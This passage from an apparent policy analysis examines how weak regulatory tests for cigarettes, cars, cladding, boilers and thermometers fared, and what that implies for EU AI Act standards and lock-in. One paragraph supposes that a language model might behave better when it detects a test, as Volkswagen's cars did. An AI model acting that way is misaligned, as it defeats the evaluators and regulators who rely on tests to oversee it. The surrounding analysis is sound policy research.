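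Disclosure alone is too weak, because a provider can fully document a misleading explanation. The randomisation check could serve as a minimum requirement for methods presented as reflecting what a model has learned. A method that failed it would be ruled out, but passing would not be enough to presume a method faithful. Where a simple model works nearly as well as a complex one, a provider can avoid much of the problem by using it. A lender using a short points table, for example, can show how each item changed the total without having to estimate it afterwards.

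User tests can also detect some misleading explanations if testers plant a fault. For example, a tester could show doctors the answers and explanations of the X-ray model that relied on chest drains, without mentioning the drains, and count how many doctors notice the problem. An explanation that is persuasive but false would fail this test because it would point the doctors to the lung instead of the drains. The result covers only the faults that testers think to plant, so it supports a claim about oversight better than a claim that every explanation is true.

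So the claim holds for much of Articles 13 and 14, provided the user tests have known right answers. It is weaker for a person contesting one decision, who needs the reason given for that decision to be true. Tests could at least include people in her position. A tester could put a wrong employment date in an applicant's file, have the system reject the application, and see whether the explanation helps the applicant find the error. Articles 13 and 14 concern deployers and overseers, so a standard written only for them might well leave that test out.

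## Earlier laws that relied on weak tests

Regulators relied on weak tests long before AI. Cigarettes, cars and the cladding on tall buildings all passed official tests and then did much worse in ordinary use. Steam boiler rules and thermometers are more encouraging examples, because both were crude at first and people improved them.

### Cigarettes

A smoking machine draws fixed puffs through a lit cigarette and traps the smoke so a laboratory can weigh the tar and nicotine. *How are TNCO values determined?*, a guide by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, compares the settings of the ISO method with those of the stricter Canadian Intense method and with the habits of an average smoker.

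| | ISO method | Canadian Intense | Average smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of a puff | 35 ml | 55 ml | 53 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Share of filter holes blocked | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The tiny holes around the filter let in fresh air, which dilutes the smoke, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips.

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted nearly the same settings for the smoking machine and told manufacturers that they could generally advertise the resulting tar and nicotine figures without breaking the law. This was a safe harbour, a legal protection for using a named method. The machine was not meant to imitate a smoker. The FTC later explained in the Federal Register (2008) that no test at the time could reproduce human smoking, so it had wanted one method for comparing brands. The decision was reasonable on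 the evidence of 1966, when most health officials believed that less tar meant less lung cancer.

EU Directive 2014/40 allows a cigarette to emit at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and it requires laboratories to measure these with the ISO smoking-machine method. This mandatory test is stricter than a rebuttable presumption of conformity.

Manufacturers lowered the machine's readings with filters, faster-burning paper and the ventilation holes, according to the US National Cancer Institute. If four-fifths of each puff is fresh air from the holes, the ISO machine's 35 ml puff contains 7 ml of smoke. A smoker who covers all the holes and takes a 55 ml puff gets nearly eight times as much. Smokers of weak cigarettes also puff harder and more often to get the nicotine they need.

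In 2018, RIVM tested 100 brands with the Canadian method. Every brand gave at least twice the declared levels, and some gave more than 20 times as much. It repeated the exercise for RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), using a World Health Organization method that also blocks the holes. Every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, even after an allowance for measurement error. These are some of the tar figures:

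| Brand | ISO method | Holes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 mg | 17 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

The ISO method does not even rank cigarettes correctly, although the FTC had wanted the machine for this kind of comparison. In ISO tests, Karelia S Crème yields less than a third as much tar as Gauloises Brunes, but it yields far more than the Gauloises when the ventilation holes in its filter are blocked.

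The stricter methods also have flaws. They block every filter hole, while the average smoker blocks about half, so they may overestimate what people inhale. But *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* reports that even intense machine smoking may underestimate it, because real smokers leave less time between puffs. It estimates that smokers probably get at least twice the ISO figures. It is therefore fairly clear that the ISO figures are too low, though the size of the error is uncertain.

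In the United States, the FTC itself came to doubt the test. In 1994 it helped persuade the National Cancer Institute to convene experts, and in 1997 it proposed changes to the test. The cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing method, while health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. That review concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. The FTC withdrew its 42-year-old guidance in November 2008.

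The four big American manufacturers opposed the withdrawal. One warned that without a common method, each company would measure tar in its own way and confuse consumers. That argument had some force because the FTC had no better test ready, but by then the common method was confusing consumers too.

Europe has taken longer. In October 2017, a Dutch minister asked the European Commission for a new method (DutchNews.nl, 2017). The following year, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch charity, asked the product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. When the authority refused, the foundation sued, and the Rotterdam District Court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

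The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2022, in case C-160/20, that the directive was valid and that manufacturers had to use the ISO method. Its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), explains that the Court could not judge the directive by the studies of real smoking because they appeared after the EU adopted it in April 2014. The tobacco industry's part in writing the ISO standards did not invalidate the directive either.

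The judgment left the foundation one argument. The EU had not published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so they did not bind the general public. If they did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court could apply a method suited to cigarettes "consumed as intended". The Rotterdam court then decided that the ISO method was inconsistent with the directive. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the foundation's argument in April 2026, in case C-155/24. Its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that the foundation could not rely on other methods because it had been able to read the standards. The Court added that the EU must give people free access to such standards and bear the cost.

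By this time few people defended the test on its merits. According to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on the foundation's own website, the Dutch authority and the health ministry agree in principle that the method is inadequate. Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) points out that the Commission has the power to adapt the method. In April the European Commission (2026) said it intended to propose new tobacco legislation within the year, but a spokesperson later declined to confirm a December date (Clearing the Air, *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*).

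Legislators would also have to reconsider the limits if they adopted a new method. If they required the filter holes to be blocked during testing and kept the limit at 10 mg of tar, every cigarette brand in RIVM's 2023 study would become illegal.

### Cars

Under the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds. It accelerated gently, averaged about 34 km/h and stood still for nearly a quarter of the time. The laboratory analysed the exhaust to calculate how much fuel the car used and how much carbon dioxide (CO2) it emitted per kilometre.

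Europe had used the cycle since the early 1990s. In 2009 the EU adopted CO2 limits for each manufacturer's new cars, based on the test results. Several countries also based car taxes on those results. A lower laboratory figure could therefore save the manufacturer and its customers money, even if the car used no less fuel on the road.

The rules let manufacturers fit favourable tyres, charge the battery fully before the test and leave the air conditioning off. Some real improvements also did better in the laboratory than on the road. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when a car is stationary, save fuel in traffic, but they save more in the test because the car stands still for so much of it.

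Drivers could see the difference, since anyone can compare the fuel they buy with the distance they drive. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, collected such records from drivers' websites, leasing companies and car magazines. Successive editions of its *From Laboratory to Road* reports put the average excess of real CO2 emissions over the official figures at roughly:

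| Year of registration | Real emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 9% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

The data changed somewhat between editions, so the trend is more reliable than the individual steps. Official average CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 31%, from about 170 g/km in 2001 to 118 g/km in 2016. Adding the gap between laboratory and road emissions, 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016, gives 185 and 168 g/km. On that basis emissions fell by only about 10%, so most of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

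Volkswagen cheated outright on a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Its software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found far higher emissions when they measured cars on the road with portable equipment, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015.

A United Nations working group started designing the NEDC's replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in the late 2000s, before this scandal, although CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim* places the new test's arrival after it, in 2017. The WLTP is longer and faster than the NEDC and has stricter rules for preparing the car. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017, about ten years after the design work started, and to nearly all new cars a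 year later.

The EU also arranged to check the new test. Cars registered since 2021 carry meters that record how much fuel or electricity they use, and the law requires the Commission to compare these data with the official figures, as the European Environment Agency explains. With these data, researchers no longer have to depend on drivers who volunteer their fuel records. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) uses data from about 8 million cars, and *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study in the JRC's repository, uses data from 7.7 million.

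The first results were much better than under the NEDC, but still poor. For cars registered in 2021, real emissions were 23.7% above the official figure for petrol and 18.1% above it for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The difference for petrol was 34.6 g/km, so a car with an official figure of 146 g/km really emitted about 181 g/km. The gap may be growing again. An earlier ICCT analysis of German drivers' records, which gave lower figures overall, found that the gap rose from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022.

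Plug-in hybrids, which have a battery as well as an engine, are the worst case. Data for 2024, published by the European Environment Agency in September 2026, show that they emit six times the official figure on average, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The gap has widened every year since 2021.

The cause is mainly an assumption about how much people drive on the battery. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 g/km when running on its engine, and the official calculation assumes that it covers 80% of its distance on the battery. The official figure is then 30 g/km. An owner who seldom charges the car and covers only 20% of the distance on the battery emits 120 g/km. The EU has introduced less generous assumptions, and T&E says carmakers are trying to weaken them. These assumptions are much easier to debate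 now that the meters show how people drive.

### Cladding on tall buildings

British regulators relied on two very different kinds of fire test for the outside of buildings. To award Class 0, a laboratory exposed small samples of a material, all less than a metre long, to heat and flame. It measured how far flames spread across the surface and how much heat the material gave off.

The other test, BS 8414, uses a complete section of wall more than eight metres high, including the cladding, insulation and fixings. The testers light a stack of timber at the bottom and record the temperatures above it. Under the usual pass criteria, BR 135, the wall fails if the temperature five metres above the fire opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

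In England, the law required only that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". For tall buildings, official guidance advised either using Class 0 surfaces (or a corresponding European class) with insulation that would hardly burn, or making sure the whole wall met the BR 135 criteria. Under the Building Act 1984, following the guidance counted as evidence that a builder had obeyed the law, which was similar to a presumption of conformity but weaker.

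In June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread to the cladding and over the whole building. It killed 72 people (Specification Online, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report*, 2024). The public inquiry identified the cladding panels as the main reason the flames spread so fast. Each panel had a layer of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium, so a test that examines mostly the panel's surface mostly tests the aluminium.

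The final report from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) criticises both kinds of test. According to Grange (2024), a barrister who acted as counsel to the Inquiry, it found that people relied too much on small tests such as Class 0, which give no relevant information about how fire spreads up the outside of a building, and that the large test had only limited relevance. Residents of such blocks were normally told to stay in their flats if a fire broke out elsewhere. The Inquiry concluded that this advice is safe only if the risk of fire spreading through the external wall is negligible, a condition that a wall holding out for 15 minutes doesn't meet.

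Manufacturers also misused the tests, as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's report describes. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a BS 8414 test in 2014 with fire-resistant boards placed at critical points on the wall, but did not mention the boards in its marketing. A BS 8414 pass applies only to the exact combination of materials tested, yet Kingspan, another insulation maker, used a test of one particular wall to advertise its product as suitable for tall buildings in general. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly they performed when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell.

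Warnings had come long before. After a fatal fire in a Scottish tower block in 1999, a committee of MPs doubted that small-scale tests were adequate for cladding. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large-scale test for the government, which did not publish the result or tighten its guidance in response.

England banned combustible materials in the external walls of new tall residential buildings in December 2018. It removed Class 0 from its guidance in March 2025, about 25 years after the MPs' report. BS 8414 is still used for some buildings. Grange notes that the Inquiry made no firm recommendation to change the testing regime, though she sees "very strong pointers" in that direction.

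### Steam boilers

American boiler makers had few common rules in the nineteenth century. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports 159 boiler explosions in 1880. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager from the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler thought the cause was a defect "impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015).

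Massachusetts set up a five-member board to write rules. J. F. Ahern, an engineering company, says the first version of the rules was three pages long and that manufacturers complained of "needless government interference". The state published its rules in 1908. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, the society formed its own committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915, which most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote into law.

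The engineers of 1915 could not predict exactly when a boiler would burst, so they left a wide margin. The code calculated the highest working pressure as

P = (S × t × E) / (R × 5)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the joint as a share of the plate's strength, and R the radius of the boiler. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, plates half an inch thick, joints 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the estimated bursting pressure is 733 pounds per square inch. Dividing by five gives a limit of 147. The estimate could be badly wrong and the boiler would still hold.

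The margin did not solve the problem of hidden defects. The Brockton boiler had cracked where its plates overlapped, and an inspector could not see the crack. Because engineers could not test for such cracks, the code ruled out the overlapping joints that tended to produce them in larger boilers. It required the plates to meet edge to edge under covering strips instead.

According to ASME, the code's committee included manufacturers, users and government agencies. Later committees kept revising the code, reducing the safety factor to four and then to 3.5 as materials and inspection improved.

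It is hard to say how many lives the code saved. There seems to be no sound series of accident figures from before and after it, and some explosions would have been prevented anyway by better steel and by the spread of electric motors, which let many factories do without a boiler. But the code very plausibly helped, because it dealt directly with known causes of explosions.

### Thermometers

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains how scientists learned to measure temperature reliably without already having a reliable measurement. Early thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal parts. This works only if the liquid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads only about 44. To find out which is right, scientists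 would need to know the true temperature, which the thermometer was supposed to provide.

Even the boiling point of water was uncertain, because it varies slightly between vessels. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended an improvement that did not require a complete theory of boiling: makers should put the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the temperature was steadier.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided the circularity by reasoning that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so he rejected them as a standard. Air thermometers agreed more closely. This test could show that a type was unfit, but it could not prove that a type was accurate. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through the theory of heat, which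 let physicists calculate the remaining errors of air thermometers.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, then correct it using what they learned. This is probably the best argument for early standards in AI, since it suggests that waiting for a perfect measurement may mean waiting forever. The comparison with legal standards is limited, though, because no law required Regnault to keep using mercury.

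### What separated harm from progress

These five cases are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often a weak test does harm. The first three are famous because they went badly, while the other two support the opposite point. Plenty of tests, like the cylinder for small toy parts, work without attracting attention. The cases do suggest what makes harm more likely.

| | Could people see the failures? | Was there an easy way to look better on the test alone? | Did experience lead to revision? |
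|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Hardly | Yes, holes in the filter | After 42 years in the US, not yet in the EU |
| Cars | Yes, in fuel bills | Yes, loose test rules | Yes, but slowly |
| Cladding | Only in rare fires | Yes, a favourable sample or test wall | Mostly after Grenfell |
| Boilers | Yes, in explosions | Few | Yes, regularly |
| Thermometers | Yes, by comparing instruments | No | Yes, over many decades |

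Visible failures helped to get weak tests corrected, but they were not enough. A burst boiler is obvious, and an insurer has to pay for it. A smoker who gets lung cancer cannot tell whether another brand would have been less harmful. Drivers knew for years that their cars used more fuel than advertised, yet the gap kept growing because taxes and compliance with fleet limits still depended on the official figure. Even a failure in the government's own cladding test led to no change.

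The ability to design for the test seems to matter more. Every manufacturer in these cases, including boiler makers, had a reason to do this, but it does little harm if the easiest way to pass is to give the product the property the test is meant to measure. An inspector tested a new boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The simplest way to pass was to build a strong boiler, whereas a cigarette maker could pass by making holes in paper.

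Revising the tests depended on a second source of evidence that the manufacturers did not control. RIVM had another smoking method, and the ICCT had drivers' fuel records. Revision also depended on someone with the power to change the test. The boiler committee could change its own code, but the Dutch foundation, despite having good evidence, spent eight years in litigation without getting the test changed.

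### How far AI resembles these cases

AI providers have at least as many ways to design for a test as car makers did. They can choose a favourable metric or tune a system on familiar test questions. A language model might even behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, but without anyone having programmed it to. This behaviour could be harder for investigators to trace than Volkswagen's code, because it could be spread across billions of model parameters.

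The harm from many high-risk AI systems will also be more like the harm from cigarettes than from boilers, because a rejected job applicant, like a smoker, can rarely trace the harm to a faulty product. When an AI system controls dangerous machinery, the harm is easier to trace, as it is with a boiler.

AI is in one respect a harder case than any of the three failures, because experts still disagree about what a test of bias or explainability should measure. Tar and CO2 are well-defined substances that a laboratory can measure accurately. Their tests went wrong mainly because the conditions were unrealistic, and everyone could see roughly how to fix them, by blocking the holes or driving faster. A poor test of bias or explainability has no equally obvious correction. The boiler engineers' wide margin would not help much either, because a higher pass mark makes up for an imprecise test but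 not for one that measures the wrong thing. The X-ray model that looked for chest drains could have met a very high pass mark.

Weak tests are easier to correct for under the law on AI, however. An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity, whereas the Dutch authority had to accept the ISO figures. JTC 21's process standards would also let a provider adopt a better metric without waiting for a new law. Software is also easier to retest. If researchers find a better robustness test, an authority with access to the system can often run it within days, whereas RIVM had to test 20 cigarettes of every brand.

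But if that flexibility lets every AI provider choose its own metric, researchers will have no common figure to compare with real use. In the cigarette and car cases, researchers could calculate the gap between the official figures and reality because every manufacturer had used the same test. The NEDC was a poor guide to fuel consumption, but it produced one number per car, so the ICCT could track the gap for 16 years. A weak common test may therefore be worth having, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof and someone collects results from real use to check the test.

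The EU used on-board meters to collect data on how cars performed in use. An equivalent for recruitment tools might be regular reports, comparable across providers, on how well the selected candidates perform in the job. The reports could cover rejected applicants only if some employers hired a few of them anyway. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but leaves each provider to collect and analyse its own data.

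## Fixing a test method early, and why it is hard to replace later

Data from real use can show that a test is weak, but the test stays in use until someone replaces it. The European driving cycle for cars was used for about 25 years, and the EU still uses the ISO smoking method for testing cigarettes. Economists call the continued use of an inferior method lock-in. They have studied its causes since the 1980s, mostly in markets where no law stopped people from switching.

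### Lock-in without any law

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur attributed lock-in to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter sensibly picks A, and so does everyone afterwards, because B is still worth only 4. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 if those 50 people had chosen it instead.

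A test can gain value in the same way. Each new user adds results to compare with and makes it more worthwhile to write software for the test or train auditors to use it.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of a standard that is hard to replace. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Hardly anyone switched to August Dvorak's rival layout, although in US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which David cited, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

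Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's study badly designed and possibly influenced by Dvorak, who held the patent and worked for the Navy as an efficiency expert. In a better-controlled government experiment in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout to match their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that kept practising on QWERTY.

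Liebowitz and Margolis argue that proven cases of lock-in to an inferior product are rare, partly because the owner of a much better product can make money by helping people switch, for example with introductory discounts. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they also distinguish choices that people later regret from choices they could have avoided with what they knew at the time, and count only the avoidable kind as a market failure. If the EU adopted an AI test in 2027 and researchers found a much better one in 2030, the EU might regret its original choice but could not have known better then, whereas it could avoid still using the old test in 2036.

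Users may also fail to switch because each is waiting for the others. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) analyses this problem. Suppose two laboratories each earn 10 a year while both use an old test. Each would earn 15 if both moved to a new test, but only 4 if it moved alone. If each knew that the other wanted to move, one would go first and the other would follow. If a laboratory isn't sure, and thinks the other will follow with probability q, moving raises its expected earnings only when 15q + 4(1 − q) is more than 10, so q must be above about 55%. Both may therefore stay with the old test although both would prefer the new one. Farrell and Saloner showed in a 1986 paper that users may also rush to a new technology and leave those who depend on the old one worse off.

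A government can solve this coordination problem by setting a date. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one day in September 1967, which drivers could not have arranged among themselves. So although the law can make lock-in worse, it can also end it quickly if the government decides to.

### When to standardise

In 1987, David called public authorities "blind giants" because they have the most influence over the choice of a standard early on, when they know least about which one is best.

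*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (2014), by Luís Cabral and David Salant, models a regulator deciding whether to impose a single standard while the technology is still improving. With one standard, every firm benefits from an improvement to it, so each is tempted to let its rivals pay for the research. Keeping two incompatible standards for a while can therefore produce faster progress. The same reasoning favors letting several AI robustness tests compete, although much of the research on such tests comes from universities and public institutes, which have different incentives.

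Some evidence, however, supports setting standards early. *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets* (2017), by Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo, uses a survey of German firms. In very uncertain markets, formal standards were associated with more efficient innovation, and regulation with less efficient innovation. Where uncertainty was low, the reverse was true. AI is surely an uncertain market, but a cited standard is part standard and part regulation, and the study doesn't show which of the two it would resemble.

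### What the law adds

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection has less force when a legal presumption supports the old test. Metrics rarely have owners who could profit from paying other people's switching costs. A provider may switch to a better method, but it then loses the presumption for that requirement and has to defend the new method to an authority that may never have seen it, so keeping the old test is legally safer.

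A provider that has passed the old test could lose that result under a new one, and it may have designed its product, documentation and contracts around it. This gives the provider a reason to resist replacing the test, apart from the money already spent on it, which can't be recovered and so in theory should not affect the decision. Notified bodies have trained staff in the old method, and software firms sell tools that automate it. All of them know the old test well and are likely to have experts on the committee that would replace it.

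A citation also refers to one dated edition of a standard. For example, the part of the toy standard that contains the small-parts cylinder is officially listed as EN 71-1:2014+A1:2018, the 2014 edition as amended in 2018. If the committee publishes a new edition with a better test, that edition gives no presumption until the Commission cites it, and the old edition keeps its legal effect until then. References between standards can have the same effect. If a European standard on robustness required a particular dated edition of ISO/IEC 24029, a later edition would not change what providers had to do.

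Bisconti and Galisai suggest that AI standards require testers to update their libraries of realistic threats periodically, so that the content of a test could change without a new edition of the standard. This would help with outdated test cases, but not with a metric that measures the wrong thing.

### How long a new edition takes

Under Regulation 1025/2012, a new edition goes through much the same steps as the first. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) gives the Commission's averages for 2024:

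| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| The Commission prepares and adopts a request | 1.7 years |
| The standards bodies accept it | 0.1 years |
| Committees draft the standard | 3.1 years |
| The standards bodies submit it | 0.3 years |
| The Commission cites it | 0.9 years |
| Total | 6.1 years |

The comparable total before the regulation was between 9.5 and 11.8 years, so the system has become faster. If an existing request still covers the subject, the last three stages take 4.3 years on average. For AI, a revision may well need a new or extended request, because the current one expires in February 2027.

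Standards bodies must review a standard within five years. Suppose the Commission cites a robustness standard with a rough test, and researchers publish a better test three years later. If the committee waits for the regular review in year five and the revision takes an average amount of time, the better test will gain legal effect more than nine years after the citation. A committee can start sooner, and a small amendment may take less time than a whole standard. But a revision can also take longer than average. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that the revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has been under way for more than a decade.

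The parties disagree about who causes the delays. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* mainly blames the extra procedures that harmonised standards go through, and reports that other European standards take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. On those figures, harmonisation adds about half a year to the drafting of a standard that originates in Europe, but 1.7 years to one based on international work. The time the Commission takes to cite a standard has also fallen, to 0.7 years in 2026. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, complains about the stricter checks that followed the *James Elliott* judgment. But the Commission's own evaluation lists recurrent quality problems in the drafts among the causes. The checks are one of the few stages at which someone outside the committee could notice a poor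 test, so removing them would speed up bad replacements as well as good ones.

The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that most cited standards are more than five years old. This is no problem for the small-parts cylinder, since children's throats haven't changed, but an AI test written five years ago would predate ChatGPT.

### Objecting to a cited standard

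In theory, the quicker remedy is to challenge the standard's citation. Under Article 11 of the regulation, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can inform the Commission that a standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover, and must include a detailed explanation. Researchers, consumer groups and companies cannot object directly, so they must first persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The Commission decides after consulting a committee of national representatives or other experts.

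If the Commission has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it in full, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction is useful when a standard is good apart from one test, because the Commission can exclude that test and leave the rest in force.

Withdrawing a citation is procedurally harder than refusing one. When the Commission refuses a citation, it must take account of the national representatives' opinion but need not follow it, whereas a qualified majority of member states can block a decision to withdraw or restrict an existing citation. A government that doubts a test therefore has a better chance of stopping it before it is cited, though there is less evidence from use at that point.

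Objections to harmonised standards are rare. The European Commission's *Notification system* lists 24 objections notified from 2016 to 2025, with eight in 2023 and none in 2019 or 2021. The EU has several thousand harmonised standards, so on average fewer than about one in a thousand attracts an objection each year. Most of the 24 concern physical products such as lawnmowers, lifejackets and respirator masks. EN 71-1, the toy standard, attracted two, in 2017 and 2024.

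The small number could mean that most standards are good, or that governments find the procedure too much trouble. The European Commission's evaluation gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that the system of objections "is considered to be too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, has also asked for smoother handling of objections and simpler revision of existing standards.

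A dispute over a standard can last for years. In one of the older cases, Germany objected in 2015 to the standard for wood flooring, among others, because it thought the standard did not deal adequately with dangerous substances released into indoor air. The Commission decided in January 2017 to keep the citation with a restriction. The standard remained cited throughout the dispute, which ended when Germany lost its court challenge in December 2020.

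If an authority withdraws a standard before a better one is ready, every provider that relied on the old one loses its presumption of conformity at once, including those with good products. This probably makes regulators slow to withdraw even a test they distrust.

### The 2026 proposal

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation aims mainly to produce standards faster. According to EUbusiness, it would set deadlines for the standards bodies, provide for interim documents, allow more use of specifications written elsewhere, and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that the Commission wants an expert centre to steer standardisation across policy areas.

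Faster drafting would help replacement standards as well as first editions, but none of the measures in these two accounts covers objections to a cited standard or its withdrawal. Interim documents could also give a test legal effect earlier, when people know even less about it. They would do little harm if the full standard replaced them promptly, but an interim document may be hard to change once providers have built their compliance around it.

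### A ten-year model

A simple model with illustrative figures shows what is at stake. A rough test is worth 10 a year to society. At the end of year three, researchers produce a better test worth 25 a year, and moving everyone to it costs 20. Over ten years there are three possible results:

- Adopt the rough test early and replace it: 3 × 10 + 7 × 25 − 20 = 185.
- Wait for the better test: 7 × 25 = 175.
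- Adopt the rough test early and never replace it: 10 × 10 = 100.

Early adoption gains 10 compared with waiting if the test method is later replaced, and loses 75 if it isn't. If p is the probability of replacement, early adoption is at least as good as waiting when 185p + 100(1 − p) is at least 175, so p must be at least 75/85, or about 88%.

This depends heavily on how good the rough test is. Waiting yields 175 in every row of the following table.

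| Yearly worth of the rough test | Early, then replaced | Early, never replaced | Replacement must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 140 | −50 | early adoption never pays |
| 5 | 170 | 50 | early adoption never pays |
| 10 | 185 | 100 | 88% likely |
| 15 | 200 | 150 | 50% likely |
| 18 | 209 | 180 | early adoption always pays |

Early adoption is never worthwhile below the lower turning point, about 6.7, and always worthwhile above the upper one, about 17.5. A test has negative value if it leads people to trust products they would otherwise have checked, as the tar figures on cigarette packets did. An AI test could have this effect in biometrics, where following a standard can let a provider avoid assessment by a notified body.

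The model also assigns no value to the years of waiting. If the evidence providers put together on their own when there is no standard is worth even 4 a year, waiting yields 187, more than early adoption does, even when replacement is certain.

Slow standardisation is a reason to adopt a test early if it affects all standards equally, but a reason to wait if it mainly affects replacements. Suppose that the EU needs two years to standardise the better test, whether or not there is an old one to replace. Waiting then yields 5 × 25 = 125, while early adoption with replacement yields 5 × 10 + 5 × 25 − 20 = 155, so early adoption is better if replacement is more than about 45% likely. But if a first standard takes effect immediately and a replacement takes one year longer, waiting yields 175 and early adoption yields at most 170, so early adoption is worse even if replacement is certain. The EU's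 averages don't separate first editions from revisions, so they can't show which case is closer to the EU's situation.

In the basic model, replacing the test method is clearly worthwhile for society because it costs 20 and brings an extra 15 a year for seven years, or 105. It is difficult because providers and test laboratories would pay most of the 20, while most of the benefit would go to people like job applicants, few of whom have heard of the committee.

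Nobody seems to have measured how often a substantially better test replaces a cited one within ten years. The age of most citations, the cement revision and the small number of objections suggest that 88% is optimistic for an ordinary harmonised standard. JTC 21 may do better, since it has promised to start on the next version immediately if it skips the formal vote on a draft, but the Commission would still have to cite that version.

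### The case for moving early

Waiting to fix a test method has disadvantages that the basic model leaves out. When each provider chooses its own way to demonstrate compliance, two equally good recruitment tools can get different verdicts because one company wrote a more persuasive file. With a common test, even a flawed one, both tools are at least judged by the same method, and an authority that finds the flaw knows which products it affects.

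The lack of a standard hurts small firms most, because the cost of working out how to prove conformity does not fall with company size. If the legal and technical work costs €200,000, that is 10% of annual sales for a firm with sales of €2 million but 0.1% for one with €200 million. Until EN 18031 was harmonised in 2025, no harmonised standard covered certain cybersecurity duties for radio equipment, and Smith reports that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body instead of assessing their own products.

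Small firms also need a say in the standard, because otherwise it may suit only their larger competitors. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other small-business groups, welcomes the aims of the Commission's proposal but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

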